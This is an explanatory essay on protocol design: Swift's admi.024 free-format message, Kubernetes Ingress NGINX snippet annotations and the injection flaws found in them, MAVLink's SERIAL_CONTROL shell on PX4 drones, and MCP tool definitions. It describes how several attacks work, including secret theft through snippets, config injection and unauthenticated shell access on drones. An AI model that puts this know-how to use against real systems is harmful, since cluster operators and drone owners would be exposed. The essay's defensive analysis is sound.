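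Swift proposed the new message as a one-way notice that needs no reply, and expected it to help retire the free-format MT messages. Reviewers broadened its scope before it was created. The Swiss delegation said the purpose was rather broadly defined and asked whether cash management was the right business area. The group that evaluates securities messages noted that people in treasury, commodities and securities also used the MT n99. It recommended a generic area, since a restrictive one might lead to a second proposal later. Swift moved the message to admi, the administration area.

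In its *Change Request for the update of an External Code Set*, the CBPR+ working group then reported that the existing type codes did not cover every use of the MT n99. It asked for eight more so that the industry could use admi.024 as it had used the MT n99. Most of the new codes cover specific subjects, such as a merger, new opening hours or the closure of an account, but the request defines one, INFO, as "Sharing of information". The reviewers accepted the request.

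admi.024 recreates the free-format message but adds a code to label it. The code helps a receiving bank send notices about opening hours to one team and notices about mergers to another. Software can also check that the code is on the list, but it can't easily check that the narrative fits the code, and the code INFO fits almost any narrative.

Some of the new codes cover more serious matters than opening hours. SYST is for requesting access to a system, which is odd because senders of this message don't expect a reply. SSIS is for announcing a change to standing settlement instructions, which tell a bank which accounts to use for future payments. The notice doesn't move money, but a clerk or program that acts on a false one could send later payments to the wrong account.

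Since November 2025, any two banks have been able to use admi.024 if both agree. Swift had planned to require every institution to receive it from November 2026, but the August deferral probably postponed that requirement too. Swift is also reviewing its target dates for retiring the MT 199 and MT 299.

### How far central control reached

Central control worked well for payment instructions. According to Swift, more than 98% of them were in ISO 20022 format by August 2026. The network could recognise each old instruction by its type number, most had a structured replacement, and Swift could convert messages from banks that were late to switch. CBPR+ could also remove Supplementary Data from a payment message and expect it to stay out, because Swift validates everyone's traffic.

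Free text was harder to control, only partly for technical reasons. Swift's members have to pay for and install every change, and they also own Swift, which sets the deadlines. When several communities formally asked for more time in 2026, Swift consulted other payment systems and agreed. The decision was not surprising, since enforcing the deadline could have led to rejected payments, while moving it mainly meant delay.

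One operator's decision also affects many other payment systems. The Bank of England deferred its whole November release to stay aligned with Swift, according to its *Delay to the November 2026 RTGS standards release*. Fedwire, the US system for large payments, moved its release to November 2027, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Fedwire® Funds Service’s November 2026 release rescheduled to November 2027* (2026). With so many systems tied to one date, the least prepared banks can delay changes that others are ready for.

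The effort can succeed even if the MT n99 survives. If investigations, cancellations and tracker updates move to their own messages, and Swift's 2% estimate is about right, free-format payment traffic should fall from 200 million messages a month to under 4 million. Swift could check this without reading the text of any message by counting the MT 199s each bank sends. A bank whose count barely falls after the switch is probably still conducting investigations in free text, and Swift could raise this with the bank.

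## Kubernetes Ingress: vendor annotations that carried raw configuration

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs applications across a group of computers, called a cluster. Swift can reject a message because all its members' traffic crosses one network, but the Kubernetes project has no such control because other people run its software on their own machines. The Kubernetes Ingress interface is a small standard format for directing web traffic to applications in a cluster. Many competing programs implement Ingress, and one of the most popular let users attach raw web server configuration to it.

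### What the form can express

To put an application on the web, a team creates an Ingress object, which consists mainly of rules. Each rule gives a host name, a path and the service that should receive matching requests. In an example from the Kubernetes documentation page *Ingress*, requests for foo.bar.com/foo go to port 4200 of one service and requests for foo.bar.com/bar go to port 8080 of another. The object has no effect until a program called an Ingress controller reads it and configures a web server or a cloud provider's load balancer to match. A rule like this is a narrow action because it can only send certain requests to a named service.

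Ingress leaves out much of what websites need. It covers only web traffic (HTTP and HTTPS), so it can't route connections to a database. It allows one port for encrypted traffic and assumes that decryption happens at the entrance to the cluster. It can't keep a visitor on the same copy of an application from one request to the next, or adjust the share of traffic each copy receives.

Controllers differ even on what the Ingress specification covers. One of its three path-matching types, ImplementationSpecific, leaves the matching to the controller. In the documentation, the wildcard *.foo.com covers only one level, so it matches bar.foo.com but not baz.bar.foo.com. According to API7's *Ingress and Gateway API Support*, the company's controller matches both. A team that switched to that controller could expose an address it had meant to leave out.

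The form is a lowest common denominator, with rules simple enough for both a cloud load balancer and a small web server to follow. Kubernetes' *KEP-1453* (2019), the proposal to complete Ingress, records that it entered beta in Kubernetes 1.1 and did not become stable until version 1.19. When that version came out, Google Open Source Blog's *Kubernetes Ingress goes GA* (2020) described Ingress as relatively lightweight and acknowledged that it did not cover many complex uses. The Kubernetes project was already working on a successor and has since frozen Ingress, which it will keep but not extend.

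### Annotations fill the gaps

An annotation is a name and a value that a user can attach to any Kubernetes object. Kubernetes stores the text, and any program that recognises the name may act on it. Controllers used annotations to offer features that the Ingress form lacked, so each of these annotations was a vendor extension, usually with a namespace in its name. The documentation advises users to look up the annotations that their controller expects.

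Some annotations became standard in practice, including one that named the controller that should handle an Ingress. Kubernetes never formally defined this annotation, but controllers widely supported it, and version 1.18 added a field to replace it.

A broader attempt to agree on annotations was less successful. *Ingress Annotations*, a file listing annotations shared by several controllers, was meant to make them as compatible as possible. It notes that Traefik, a popular controller, had several annotations of its own and did not seem to support any of the standard ones.

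Users could still move their annotations from one controller to another if the new controller's vendor had copied them. Alibaba Cloud's *Annotations supported by Higress Ingress gateways* sorts the annotations of a rival controller, Ingress NGINX, into 51 that Alibaba supports, 15 that have no effect, 48 that it plans to support and 5 that it does not support. Those 5 are the ones that carry raw configuration. Alibaba estimates that the 51 cover 90% of uses, and it adds 40 annotations of its own. Ingress NGINX had in effect created an unofficial standard with over a hundred entries, and its competitors had to decide how much of it to follow.

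### From settings to snippets

The Kubernetes project developed Ingress NGINX early on as an example implementation of Ingress. Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX Retirement* attributes the controller's popularity to its flexibility, many features and independence from any cloud provider. The controller translates each Ingress object into a configuration file for nginx, a widely used web server.

The controller's annotations ranged from simple switches to whole pieces of configuration. The table lists five, with descriptions based partly on later studies of the controller by two security companies, Wiz (in *IngressNightmare*) and Pentera.

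| Annotation | Expected value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ssl-passthrough | true or false | send encrypted connections straight to the application |
| rewrite-target | a path | change a request's path before the application receives it |
| auth-url | a web address | have another service check each request |
| auth-tls-match-cn | a text pattern | admit only clients whose certificate matches |
| configuration-snippet | any nginx configuration | whatever that configuration does |

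The last one is a passthrough command. The controller copies its value into the nginx file, and neither Kubernetes nor the Ingress form defines what the text may do. Many users wanted it only for small changes. *Allow per-namespace annotations-risk-level* (sathieu, 2025), a request to the project, gave the example of a single line that turned off one way of sending data in pieces for the storage program MinIO. With snippets, the maintainers did not have to create an annotation for every nginx option, and users did not have to wait for one.

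### How a route editor could read every secret

Kubernetes keeps passwords, encryption keys and similar data in objects called secrets. An Ingress controller needs some of them, such as a site's private key, to decrypt web traffic. By default, Ingress NGINX could read all the secrets in the cluster. It also held a token that proved its identity to Kubernetes.

On 21 October 2021, *CVE-2021-25742* (Cullen, 2021) announced that anyone who could create or update an Ingress object could use snippets to obtain every secret in the cluster. (A CVE number identifies a publicly known security flaw.) The announcement's title also listed the controller's token among the things an attacker could retrieve. The attacker writes a snippet, the controller inserts it into the configuration, and nginx carries it out with the controller's access instead of the attacker's. Security engineers call this a confused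 deputy attack, because a program with broad authority uses that authority on behalf of someone who has less.

The danger was greatest in clusters that several teams shared. With snippets enabled, permission to edit one team's routes also gave access to every team's passwords, though an administrator granting that permission might reasonably assume it covered only routes.

Upgrading alone did not fix the problem. The new versions added a setting, allow-snippet-annotations, which Cullen told administrators to set to false. An ordinary patch that rejected bad input would not have worked, because a malicious snippet was valid nginx configuration and the controller was inserting it as designed. The maintainers could not make snippets safe without restricting what the snippets could do, and removing them would have broken every site that relied on them, which is probably why they left the choice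 to administrators.

GitLab's *Disabling allowSnippetAnnotations prevents smartcard ingress configuration snippet from being set* reports that GitLab, which makes a software development platform, turned snippets off by default in its installation package because of the 2021 flaw. This disabled a snippet that GitLab itself used for smart card login. A later change, described in GitLab's *NGINX*, turned snippets back on by default and added a recommended list of forbidden words, the kind of safeguard Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.

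### Stricter defaults and their exceptions

The maintainers eventually changed the defaults. Snippets are now off unless an administrator enables them, according to *ConfigMaps*, the controller's list of settings. Version 1.12 also sorted annotations by risk. According to Nachtrub's *ingress-nginx 1.12 & allow-snippet-annotations*, the controller rates snippets as critical and by default accepts only annotations rated high or lower. An administrator who wants snippets must therefore change two settings.

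Some administrators changed both settings. Phalanx's *Ingress-nginx Helm values reference* shows that the platform, built for the Rubin Observatory, enables snippets and raises the permitted risk to critical because one component, Gafaelfawr, requires them.

The risk level applies to the whole controller, so allowing the one harmless line for MinIO meant allowing any snippet from anyone who could edit a route. This is why sathieu asked for exceptions by namespace, which in Kubernetes means a division of a cluster. Even that would have exempted everything in the namespace, because the controller rates the type of annotation and not its text.

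### Narrow fields that were also hatches

Attackers could still insert nginx configuration when snippets were turned off. On 24 March 2025, Wiz and the Kubernetes project disclosed five flaws in Ingress NGINX, several of which allowed this through annotations that appeared to have a narrow purpose.

The controller built its configuration file by inserting user-supplied values, including the value of auth-url, into a template. If someone supplied a web address followed by characters that ended the instruction, nginx read whatever came next as a new instruction. The annotation had a narrow purpose, but its value became part of a program, as with the template parameters in Google's SQL tools.

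Checking the values helped in some cases. Version 1.12.0 compared annotations with strict patterns by default, and Wiz found that this blocked the auth-url attack, but it did not block the attack through auth-tls-match-cn. That annotation's check required the value to begin with certain characters and the rest to be a valid text pattern, and a value could meet both conditions and still end the instruction. A third flaw was in the controller's handling of annotations for copying traffic to a second destination. The harmful text could arrive in the Ingress object's identifier, which was not an annotation, so the annotation checks did not cover it.

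The most serious flaw, CVE-2025-1974, was in the checker that validated Ingress objects before the controller accepted them. The checker built a trial configuration from each object and ran nginx in test mode on it. Wiz found that an injected instruction could make nginx load and run an attacker's code during the test. Other programs in the cluster could send objects directly to the checker without logging in, so an attacker no longer needed permission to edit routes. Kubernetes' *Ingress-nginx CVE-2025-1974* warned that anything on the cluster's internal network had a good chance of taking over the whole cluster. The maintainers removed the nginx test from the checker.

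According to Wiz's timeline, its researchers found ways around the first proposed fixes for three of the five flaws. Pentera then built on Wiz's work and found three more annotations open to injection: one that set up a permanent redirect, one that gave a site an additional name, and rewrite-target.

More flaws followed in 2026. Datadog's *Kubernetes project issues warning on Ingress NGINX retirement* (2026) reported four that were disclosed on 2 February, all rated high. Sable, in *[Security Advisory] CVE-2026-3288*, described another, which let attackers inject configuration through rewrite-target and then run code inside the controller. Sable advised administrators to check for suspicious data in the path field as a sign of an attack. That field belongs to the standard form, so the harmful text did not have to be in an annotation. Sable, in *[Security Advisory] CVE-2026-4342*, described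 a further flaw that came from a combination of annotations.

As defined, rewrite-target passes the schema test because it only changes a path. The flaws came from how one controller implemented it. They still mattered to administrators, who have to run a controller, and the Ingress standard gave them little help because Kubernetes treats every annotation as text. A typed field would have let Kubernetes reject some malformed values before they reached any controller. Even then, a controller that pastes text into a program has to handle every value correctly, and Ingress NGINX had over a hundred annotations.

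### The retirement

In November 2025, the Kubernetes project announced that it would retire Ingress NGINX, mainly because of the controller's design and a shortage of maintainers. It singled out snippets as a design problem, writing, "Yesterday's flexibility has become today's insurmountable technical debt." For years, one or two developers had maintained the controller on evenings and weekends. They had planned to replace it with a new controller, InGate, but few people helped, and the project retired InGate as well.

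Two of the project's governing committees wrote in a joint statement, Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX*, that basic design decisions made the controller's security flaws worse, and that maintaining it would no longer be reasonable or possible, even with more resources. More developers could probably have repaired individual flaws faster, but they would still have had to choose between removing snippets and keeping them.

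According to the statement, about half of cloud native environments (roughly, those built to run on systems like Kubernetes) relied on Ingress NGINX. The figure comes from data that the monitoring company Datadog collects through its own products, so it may not be representative. Other estimates are similar. In 2025, the Kubernetes project said that over 40% of clusters used the controller, and Wiz found it on more than 41% of internet-facing clusters.

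The last release came in March 2026, four months after the announcement. None of the alternatives was a drop-in replacement for the controller. In TechTarget's *CNCF Ingress Nginx retirement could leave some users at risk*, Heinan Cabouly, who leads an infrastructure team at a medical device company, expected the move to take about nine months because of regulation. Others told the outlet that such cases were fairly rare and that many companies had already moved.

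Copies of the retired controller already in use keep running, so a company may not notice anything until someone breaks in. A bank, by contrast, notices at once when Swift removes a message type. For companies that can't migrate quickly, the security firm Chainguard maintains a version that receives security fixes but no new features.

### Gateway API: optional features with tests

The project recommends a newer interface, Gateway API, which reached its first stable release in October 2023 (Kubernetes, *Gateway API v1.0*, 2023). One of its aims was to reduce reliance on annotations that work with only one provider (Kubernetes, *Introducing ingress2gateway*, 2023).

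Gateway API divides the old form between two groups of people. A cluster operator creates a Gateway, which determines where traffic enters. An application team creates an HTTPRoute, which determines where requests go. The interface also sorts features into three levels, which Gateway API's *Conformance* defines:

| Level | What a controller must do | Conformance tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core | support the feature, or have a reasonable plan to | yes |
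| Extended | follow the common definition if it offers the feature | yes |
| Implementation-specific | follow the vendor's own definition | no |

Gateway API's extended support level lets the standard include features that only some controllers can support. Each feature can have one name, one set of typed fields and one test, and other controllers can leave it out. Under Ingress, such features usually ended up in annotations, with names and behaviour that differed by vendor.

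Gateway API's *Implementer's Guide* sets the rules for claiming conformance. A controller must pass every test for its version, although it may switch off extended features. It publishes a list of the features it supports, which users and software can read. If two of these features work together, the test suite also tests the combination. Gateway API's *Implementations* lists 20 conformant controllers. To join the list, a controller's developers must submit a test report, and a program now checks whether the controller qualifies.

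The project has also been turning common vendor extensions into standard features. Kubernetes' *Gateway API v1.5* (2026) reported that the February release made six features stable, including one that controls which other websites may call an application from a visitor's browser. Ingress NGINX users had set this through annotations. In June, version 1.6 also made stable the routes that carry plain TCP and UDP traffic, which databases and internet telephony use. Kubernetes' *Gateway API v1.6* (2026) reported that some users had previously relied on vendors' own objects, which did not work with other controllers.

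Some users want to send traffic to a host outside the cluster, such as an AI company's service. Gateway API does not allow this through ordinary Kubernetes services because of the danger of confused deputy attacks. Version 1.6 offers it through a separate, experimental object that controllers may leave out and users must enable. The name of an experimental object now starts with an X, so anyone reading a configuration can see that the object may change.

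### Raw configuration returns as an extension

Vendors can add features to Gateway API at set extension points, and some have used these to bring back raw configuration. In December 2024, F5, the company that owns NGINX, added snippets to its Gateway API controller, NGINX Gateway Fabric. F5 explained that NGINX had many features the controller did not yet expose, and that the controller overwrote any configuration users wrote by hand, which were much the same problems that had led to snippets the first time.

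The new snippets are about as powerful as the old ones. The NGINX controller's documentation, *Snippets*, warns that the controller does not validate them and that one could make the server hand out the private keys that protect its traffic. A faulty snippet can also block all further configuration changes, including other teams', until someone fixes it.

The main improvement in NGINX Gateway Fabric is that permission to edit a route no longer has to include permission to write server configuration. In Ingress NGINX, a snippet was an annotation on the route itself, so anyone who could edit the route could write one. In NGINX Gateway Fabric, a snippet is a separate object, so an operator can write one and let an application team refer to it by name without letting the team change it. The documentation recommends this arrangement, and snippets are off by default. If operators follow the advice,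 someone who can edit only routes cannot repeat the 2021 attack, but giving application teams permission to create snippets brings the problem back.

Envoy Gateway, another controller, has a similar feature. Its *Envoy Patch Policy* lets users modify the configuration that the controller generates, so they can use functions its interface lacks. This feature is also off by default, and the project warns that its results may change between versions.

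Vendors can also replace some snippets with narrower extensions. NGINX's guide once used a snippet to limit how many requests a visitor could send, but it now directs readers to the controller's dedicated policy for this. The policy is still specific to one vendor, but its definition makes its purpose clear. Other snippets will be harder to replace. HUMAN Security's *NGINX Gateway Fabric with the HUMAN Enforcer* explains that the company relies on snippets because Gateway API can't configure its add-on module for NGINX. A standard for all controllers is unlikely to add fields for one company's module. Meanwhile, NGINX has extended snippets to TCP and UDP traffic, for which Gateway API now has standard routes.

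### How portable it was in 2026

The conformance reports show how many extended features each controller supports. This table compares web-routing results from Gateway API's *v1.5* and Gateway API's *v1.7* for the controllers that appear in both, using the best result where there are several:

| Controller | Version 1.5 | Version 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| agentgateway | 35 of 35 | 43 of 43 |
| Airlock Microgateway | 33 of 35 | 38 of 43 |
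| kgateway | 32 of 35 | 37 of 43 |
| Traefik | 14 of 35 | 40 of 43 |
| Kong | 8 of 35 | 9 of 43 |

Traefik's result is the most encouraging, because the controller once seemed to ignore every shared annotation and now supports almost all the optional features. The number of features Kong supports barely changed while the list grew, so it now supports a smaller share. The comparison covers only five controllers, and the projects that report early on a new version may be the most committed to the standard.

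Support for optional features varied more across the wider set of controllers in the version 1.5 reports. Google's controller supported 11 of the 35 optional features and WSO2's supported 5. WSO2 and Kong had no optional feature in common, so a team that wanted to be able to move between all the controllers could rely only on the core features. That core is still larger and better tested than what Ingress offered. A team that needs particular optional features can use an official Gateway API tool to find the controllers that support them, whereas Ingress users had to check each vendor's documentation.

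Moving old configurations to the new interface has also become easier. Kubernetes' *Announcing Ingress2Gateway 1.0* (2026) introduced a translation tool that handles more than 30 common Ingress NGINX annotations, up from three, and warns about anything it can't translate. The supported annotations are still only about a quarter of those Alibaba counted.

So far, Gateway API's common features have stayed portable, and their number is growing. The reports count the features that controllers support, so they are less informative about the configurations that people run. A company with one snippet in its routes would have to rewrite it before changing controllers, even if both controllers had passed every test.

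## MAVLink: drone commands and a message that opens a shell

MAVLink is a message standard that many drones share with ground stations, the programs people use to plan and control flights. Most of its commands are narrow actions, but one of its messages passes raw bytes to a device on board, much as the Ingress annotations passed raw configuration to a web server. On some drones, those bytes can go to the flight computer's command shell, which runs the commands the sender types.

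### Commands with up to seven parameters

Every MAVLink message has a number and a set of typed fields. Actions such as taking off, landing and flying to a waypoint are commands, which are sent inside certain messages. Each command has its own number and up to seven parameters. MAVLink's *Dialect* advises developers to use commands for steps in a planned mission and for requests that need an acknowledgement.

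The waypoint command specifies a latitude, longitude and altitude, along with details such as how long to hover and which way to face. The winch command's four parameters specify which winch to use, what it should do, how much line to release and how fast. Both commands pass the schema test. Before the drone moves, software can also check that a waypoint is within the area where the drone is allowed to fly.

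The command that terminates the flight, usually by crashing the drone, is just as narrow.

### The common set and the dialects

The MAVLink project manages a common message set for functions that most ground stations and autopilots can use. In December 2026, the set contained 232 messages of its own, 3 more included from smaller sets, and 171 commands. The project expects compatible systems to use these definitions where they fit instead of inventing their own.

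Projects and vendors add dialects, which are files of their own messages and commands, usually built on the common set. ArduPilot, an open-source flight stack (the software that flies a vehicle), adds 73 messages and 29 commands. A file that combines the dialects in the official repository contains 392 messages and 222 commands, including one temporary placeholder command. The common set supplies about 60% of these messages and 77% of the working commands.

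The project sorts its own definitions by how widely flight stacks support them:

| Set | Condition for an entry |
|---|---|
| development | someone has proposed it; released software should not use it |
| common | at least one core flight stack has implemented it |
| standard | at least two core flight stacks have implemented it compatibly |

The owners of a dialect manage it themselves. A new dialect in the official repository must join the combined file and use only numbers from its own range, so that two vendors cannot give the same number different meanings. Vendors can also keep private copies of MAVLink, and MAVLink's *Dialects & Test Definitions* warns that these may contain unpublished entries.

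An entry needs only one implementer to join the common set. Two commands for dropping a payload were added although ArduPilot never implemented them, and they stayed on the list, marked as deprecated, after the flight stack PX4 removed them. The rules cover number clashes and support but do not limit how general an entry may be.

### Entries with open contents

Several entries in the common set have a fixed outer form and contents that the standard leaves to somebody else:

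| Entry | What the standard defines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 15 user-defined commands | the command numbers and, for ten of them, a position | the other parameters |
| TUNNEL | a code for the type of contents, and a length | up to 128 bytes |
| V2_EXTENSION | a code for the type of contents | up to 249 bytes |
| SERIAL_CONTROL | a device, a connection speed and a length | up to 70 bytes |

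Like Swift's proprietary message, TUNNEL carries private contents labeled with a numeric code. Developers should register codes below 32,768, while higher ones are for local experiments. Registration shows whose format it is, but the MAVLink specification usually doesn't define the format.

Vendors can publish typed messages in dialects, but a ground station can interpret only the dialects built into it. According to *MAVLink Customisation*, the developer guide for the widely used ground station QGroundControl, anyone with new messages must add them to one of three shared files or maintain a separate version of the program. Using TUNNEL probably saves some vendors that work.

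The PARAM_SET message is general even though it doesn't carry opaque bytes. It changes a named setting on the vehicle, and the ground station doesn't need to know in advance which names exist. One program can therefore configure many different autopilots, but a reader can't tell from the standard what a change will do.

The project sometimes closes such gaps. A message for playing tunes on the drone's buzzer carried text in a format that depended on the circuit board. In 2019 the project replaced that message with one that specifies the format.

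### From serial port to shell

A drone's GPS receiver and radio are often attached to the flight computer by serial ports, and each device has its own command language. SERIAL_CONTROL lets a technician change their settings or update their firmware through the drone instead of taking it apart.

PX4, which is open-source software that manufacturers build into their own drones, also accepts "shell" as the device. Suppose an engineer wants to know how much memory the flight computer has left:

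1. The engineer types "free" into the console window of QGroundControl.
2. QGroundControl puts the text in a SERIAL_CONTROL message, names the shell as the device and asks for a reply. It splits a longer command across several messages, so the 70-byte limit does not restrict what the engineer can type.
3. PX4 passes the bytes to NSH, the command shell of the small operating system on many flight computers.
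4. NSH runs the command, and PX4 returns the output in further SERIAL_CONTROL messages, which QGroundControl joins together on the screen.

The same steps work for any other command. PX4's *MAVLink Shell* explains that engineers can run both system commands and PX4's own modules from the shell. A checker that follows the MAVLink definition has no rule for distinguishing a request for free memory from a command that interferes with the flight.

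ArduPilot also offered a remote shell, which its *Archived:Interfacing with Pixhawk using the NSH* describes as an extension of the protocol for controlling a GPS or radio port. So the escape hatch was added to an existing message, as one more value in its list of devices.

Engineers have good reasons to want this. A flight computer has no screen or keyboard, and the drone already has a link to the ground. PX4 also has a wired system console, which engineers need when the software fails to start. For most debugging, though, PX4 recommends the MAVLink shell because it is much easier to set up. It can also help with faults that appear only in flight, when a cable is no use. An older QGroundControl guide, *MAVLink Console (Analyze View)*, points out that over Wi-Fi the console gives developers the same deep access while the vehicle is flying.

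### CVE-2026-1579

On 31 March 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned in *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026) that an attacker with access to PX4's MAVLink interface could run arbitrary shell commands without cryptographic authentication. Dolev Aviv of the security company Cyviation had reported the problem. The CVE Program's *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026) rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10 on one version of the usual scale and 9.3 on a newer version.

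MAVLink does not require authentication by default. Unless the operator turns on message signing or protects the link another way, anyone who can reach it can send any message, including SERIAL_CONTROL. PX4 left the default open to make development and testing easier, and tells manufacturers to secure the link before putting drones into service.

The record understates the problem by listing only a simulator build, version 1.16.0, as affected. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* gives the same warning about any vehicle with an unsecured link.

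CISA knew of no attacks when it published the warning. OffSeq's vulnerability tracker page, *CVE-2026-1579*, still listed no attacks and no public attack code at the end of October. The lack of attack code is little reassurance, since PX4 distributes a script that opens the shell from an ordinary terminal.

### Two separate faults

The record classifies the flaw as missing authentication, which exposes every command in the standard. On an unsecured link, a stranger can start or stop the motors, replace the mission, change settings, delete files or crash the drone. Removing SERIAL_CONTROL from MAVLink would not prevent any of these actions.

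The shell is a second fault, because it turns permission to send flight commands into control of the computer that carries them out. The table shows what remains if an operator fixes one fault, both or neither:

| Setup | A stranger who can reach the link | An attacker who controls the ground station |
|---|---|---|
| no signing, shell available | all commands and the shell | all commands and the shell |
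| no signing, shell blocked | all commands except the shell | all commands except the shell |
| signing, shell available | a few status messages | all commands and the shell |
| signing, shell blocked | a few status messages | all commands except the shell |

The second fault matters even if an attacker can already crash the drone, though a crash is often the worst that can happen in a single flight. An autopilot can check a flight command against its own rules, such as a boundary it must not cross, but a shell command may change the software that applies those rules, and its effects may outlast the flight. Some senders should also be allowed to use only some of the commands. An inspector might need to aim the camera without being able to fly the drone, and that restriction is worth little if the inspector's tablet can open a shell.

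### What signing proves

Signing lets a receiver check that a message came from a device that shares its secret key. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* specifies a 48-bit signature, which the sender calculates from the whole packet, a timestamp and the key. The receiver uses the same key to check the signature and can reject a forged or altered message. The timestamp prevents an attacker from resending a valid command recorded earlier.

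Once PX4 has a key, it rejects all but a few kinds of unsigned messages on every link. It still accepts radio-quality reports and heartbeats, which show that a system is present. It accepts unsigned warnings about nearby aircraft only on links that the operator has set up for a traffic receiver, since these receivers generally can't sign messages. An attacker can fake these unsigned messages but can't use them to open the shell.

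An encrypted radio link or a virtual private network (VPN) can also keep strangers out, and it hides the messages. Both methods fix the first fault without limiting what a sender may do after passing the check, so a signed shell command is as valid as a signed order to land.

PX4's use of a single key makes this worse. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the ground station, the autopilot and any connected camera, gimbal or second computer share that key. Each can sign messages as any of the others, so a signature shows that the sender has the key but not which device it is. An attacker who takes over the camera and obtains its key can send a shell command that appears to come from the ground station.

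PX4 used to accept the first key only over USB, which in practice required physical access. It now accepts the first key on any link, so a stranger can install one before the operator does and lock out the legitimate ground station. PX4 therefore advises operators to install the key before the drone uses an untrusted link.

### Ways to limit the shell, and what they cost

A filter on the drone could drop every SERIAL_CONTROL message, or only those that name the shell. The narrower rule would still let operators maintain the GPS and radio remotely, but the bytes exchanged with those devices would go through unexamined. A list of permitted messages would also block unfamiliar tunnels and vendor commands, but someone would have to update the list whenever a ground station needed another message.

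Any device with the shared key can claim to be another, so a filter can't safely use the sender's number to give the ground station more rights than the camera. But it can apply different rules to different physical links, as PX4 already does with aircraft warnings, so a manufacturer could allow the shell over USB and block it over the radio. The filter can also run on a separate device if the messages are only signed, because signing leaves them readable, but with a VPN it has to run where the traffic has been decrypted.

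Because PX4 is open source, a manufacturer can remove the shell from flight builds so that no operator can switch it on by mistake. The manufacturer then has to maintain and test two versions of the software, one for flight and one for debugging, and a fault in the flight version may not recur in the debugging version. Installing the debugging version also restarts the computer, which can erase evidence of the fault. Even without the shell, a remote sender may still be able to run commands if the vehicle runs scripts from files that the sender can change.

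A wired console, used as a separate maintenance channel, gives engineers full access and denies it to anyone on the radio link. It is less convenient, because nobody can plug in a cable during a flight, and ArduPilot's archived instructions for one wired connection call for a special adapter cable and a modified connector. The ports also need physical protection. PX4 warns that an exposed debug port lets someone replace all the firmware.

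Narrower messages could reduce how often engineers need a shell. MAVLink already has messages for listing and downloading logs, and another that reports an onboard computer's memory use. These suit routine questions, but an engineer diagnosing an unknown fault cannot know beforehand which command will help, so developers will probably always want a shell.

For drones in service, allowing the shell only over a cable or USB seems the best compromise, because it gives up little except debugging in flight. Manufacturers would have to add this restriction themselves. PX4 makes them responsible for securing each deployment, and its hardening checklist covers signing, physical access and networks but has no step for disabling the shell.

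## Model Context Protocol: a standard call with no fixed list of actions

MAVLink, Swift and air traffic control each have a list of defined actions plus an escape hatch. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which AI agents use outside tools, has no such list. It standardizes how an agent finds and calls tools, and whoever runs the tools decides what they do.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as tools for using a calendar or a database. A client is the part of the agent's software that connects to a server. Since its release in November 2024, MCP has become the main open standard for connecting agents to tools. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP development kits.

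### Listing tools and calling one

Suppose an agent needs to know what is in its user's calendar next Monday. The client first sends the calendar server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a definition of each tool it offers. One of them might be:

```json
{
  "name": "find_events",
  "description": "List the events on one day",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "date": { "type": "string" } },
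    "required": ["date"]
  }
}
```

The client passes these definitions to the language model, which chooses a tool and fills in the arguments. The client then sends the call (shown here without some required details about the client and protocol version):

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_events",
    "arguments": { "date": "2026-12-14" }
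  }
}
```

The server looks up the events and returns them, and the client gives the result to the model.

Another server could offer a tool named `run_command` that takes one string argument, `command`. A call to it would differ only in the tool name and the argument, which might be `rm -r invoices`, an instruction to delete a folder. The protocol allows both tools. The MCP specification uses a weather lookup and an `execute_sql` tool as examples.

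The schema test therefore has no single result for `tools/call`, so a reader has to apply it to each tool on each server. `find_events` passes, because a server that follows the definition can only return one day's events or an error. `run_command` fails for the same reason as the shop's `execute(sql)`.

Since July 2026, developers have been able to write more exact schemas, for example with conditions that make one argument depend on another. This helps developers who want narrow tools, but the protocol doesn't require tools to be narrow.

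### Why the protocol leaves out the actions

MCP has no fixed list of actions mainly because people can agree on the form of a call much sooner than on everything that software might do. Calendar companies, database vendors and many others would have had to agree on a common list first. With MCP, a developer can publish a tool for something nobody has standardised, and existing clients can use it without custom code.

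Letting servers define their own actions matters because a committee could hardly have defined those actions as fast as servers were added. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) counted 16,548 servers in the official registry on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August, a net gain of about 195 a day.

Language models also make the design workable because a model can read a tool's description when it needs the tool, whereas a bank's programmers have to know what a message means before they write software to handle it. But the tool's description is free text, so the meaning of an MCP action depends partly on the kind of field that other standards try to limit.

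Because MCP has no fixed list of actions, checks written for one server don't carry over to the next. One shop's server might offer `refund(order_id, amount)` and another's `return_payment(reference, cents)`. A model can probably use both, but an operator who wants to block refunds above 100 dollars has to write a separate rule for each. Groups that want shared actions must define them on top of MCP, as the Universal Commerce Protocol does for shopping. A server may also change its list of tools, so an operator who has already reviewed the list may need to review it again.

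Outsiders can still learn more from MCP than from Swift's proprietary message, whose contents only the two banks can interpret, because every MCP server publishes a schema for its tools. Developers follow the required format well. Afsar randomly sampled 400 servers from those in the registry that users install from npm, the main source of JavaScript packages, and tried to start each one. Only 195 completed the opening exchange, but their 2,766 tools had no serious schema errors.

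### Four hints about what a tool does

MCP has a small vocabulary for describing a tool's behaviour, in the form of four optional hints:

| Hint | What it tells the client | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | no |
| destructiveHint | whether its changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding | yes |
| idempotentHint | whether repeating the same call is safe | no |
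| openWorldHint | whether it deals with outside parties or systems | yes |

None of the hints describes how general a tool is. A tool that pays a stated sum to an outside account could accurately have the same four hint values as a tool that runs any shell command.

The specification also requires clients to treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since a server can claim that a tool only reads files when it actually deletes them. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. As Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) describes, the maintainers compromised by making every property a hint and leaving each client to decide how much weight to give it. They also kept the hints optional so publishing a server would stay easy.

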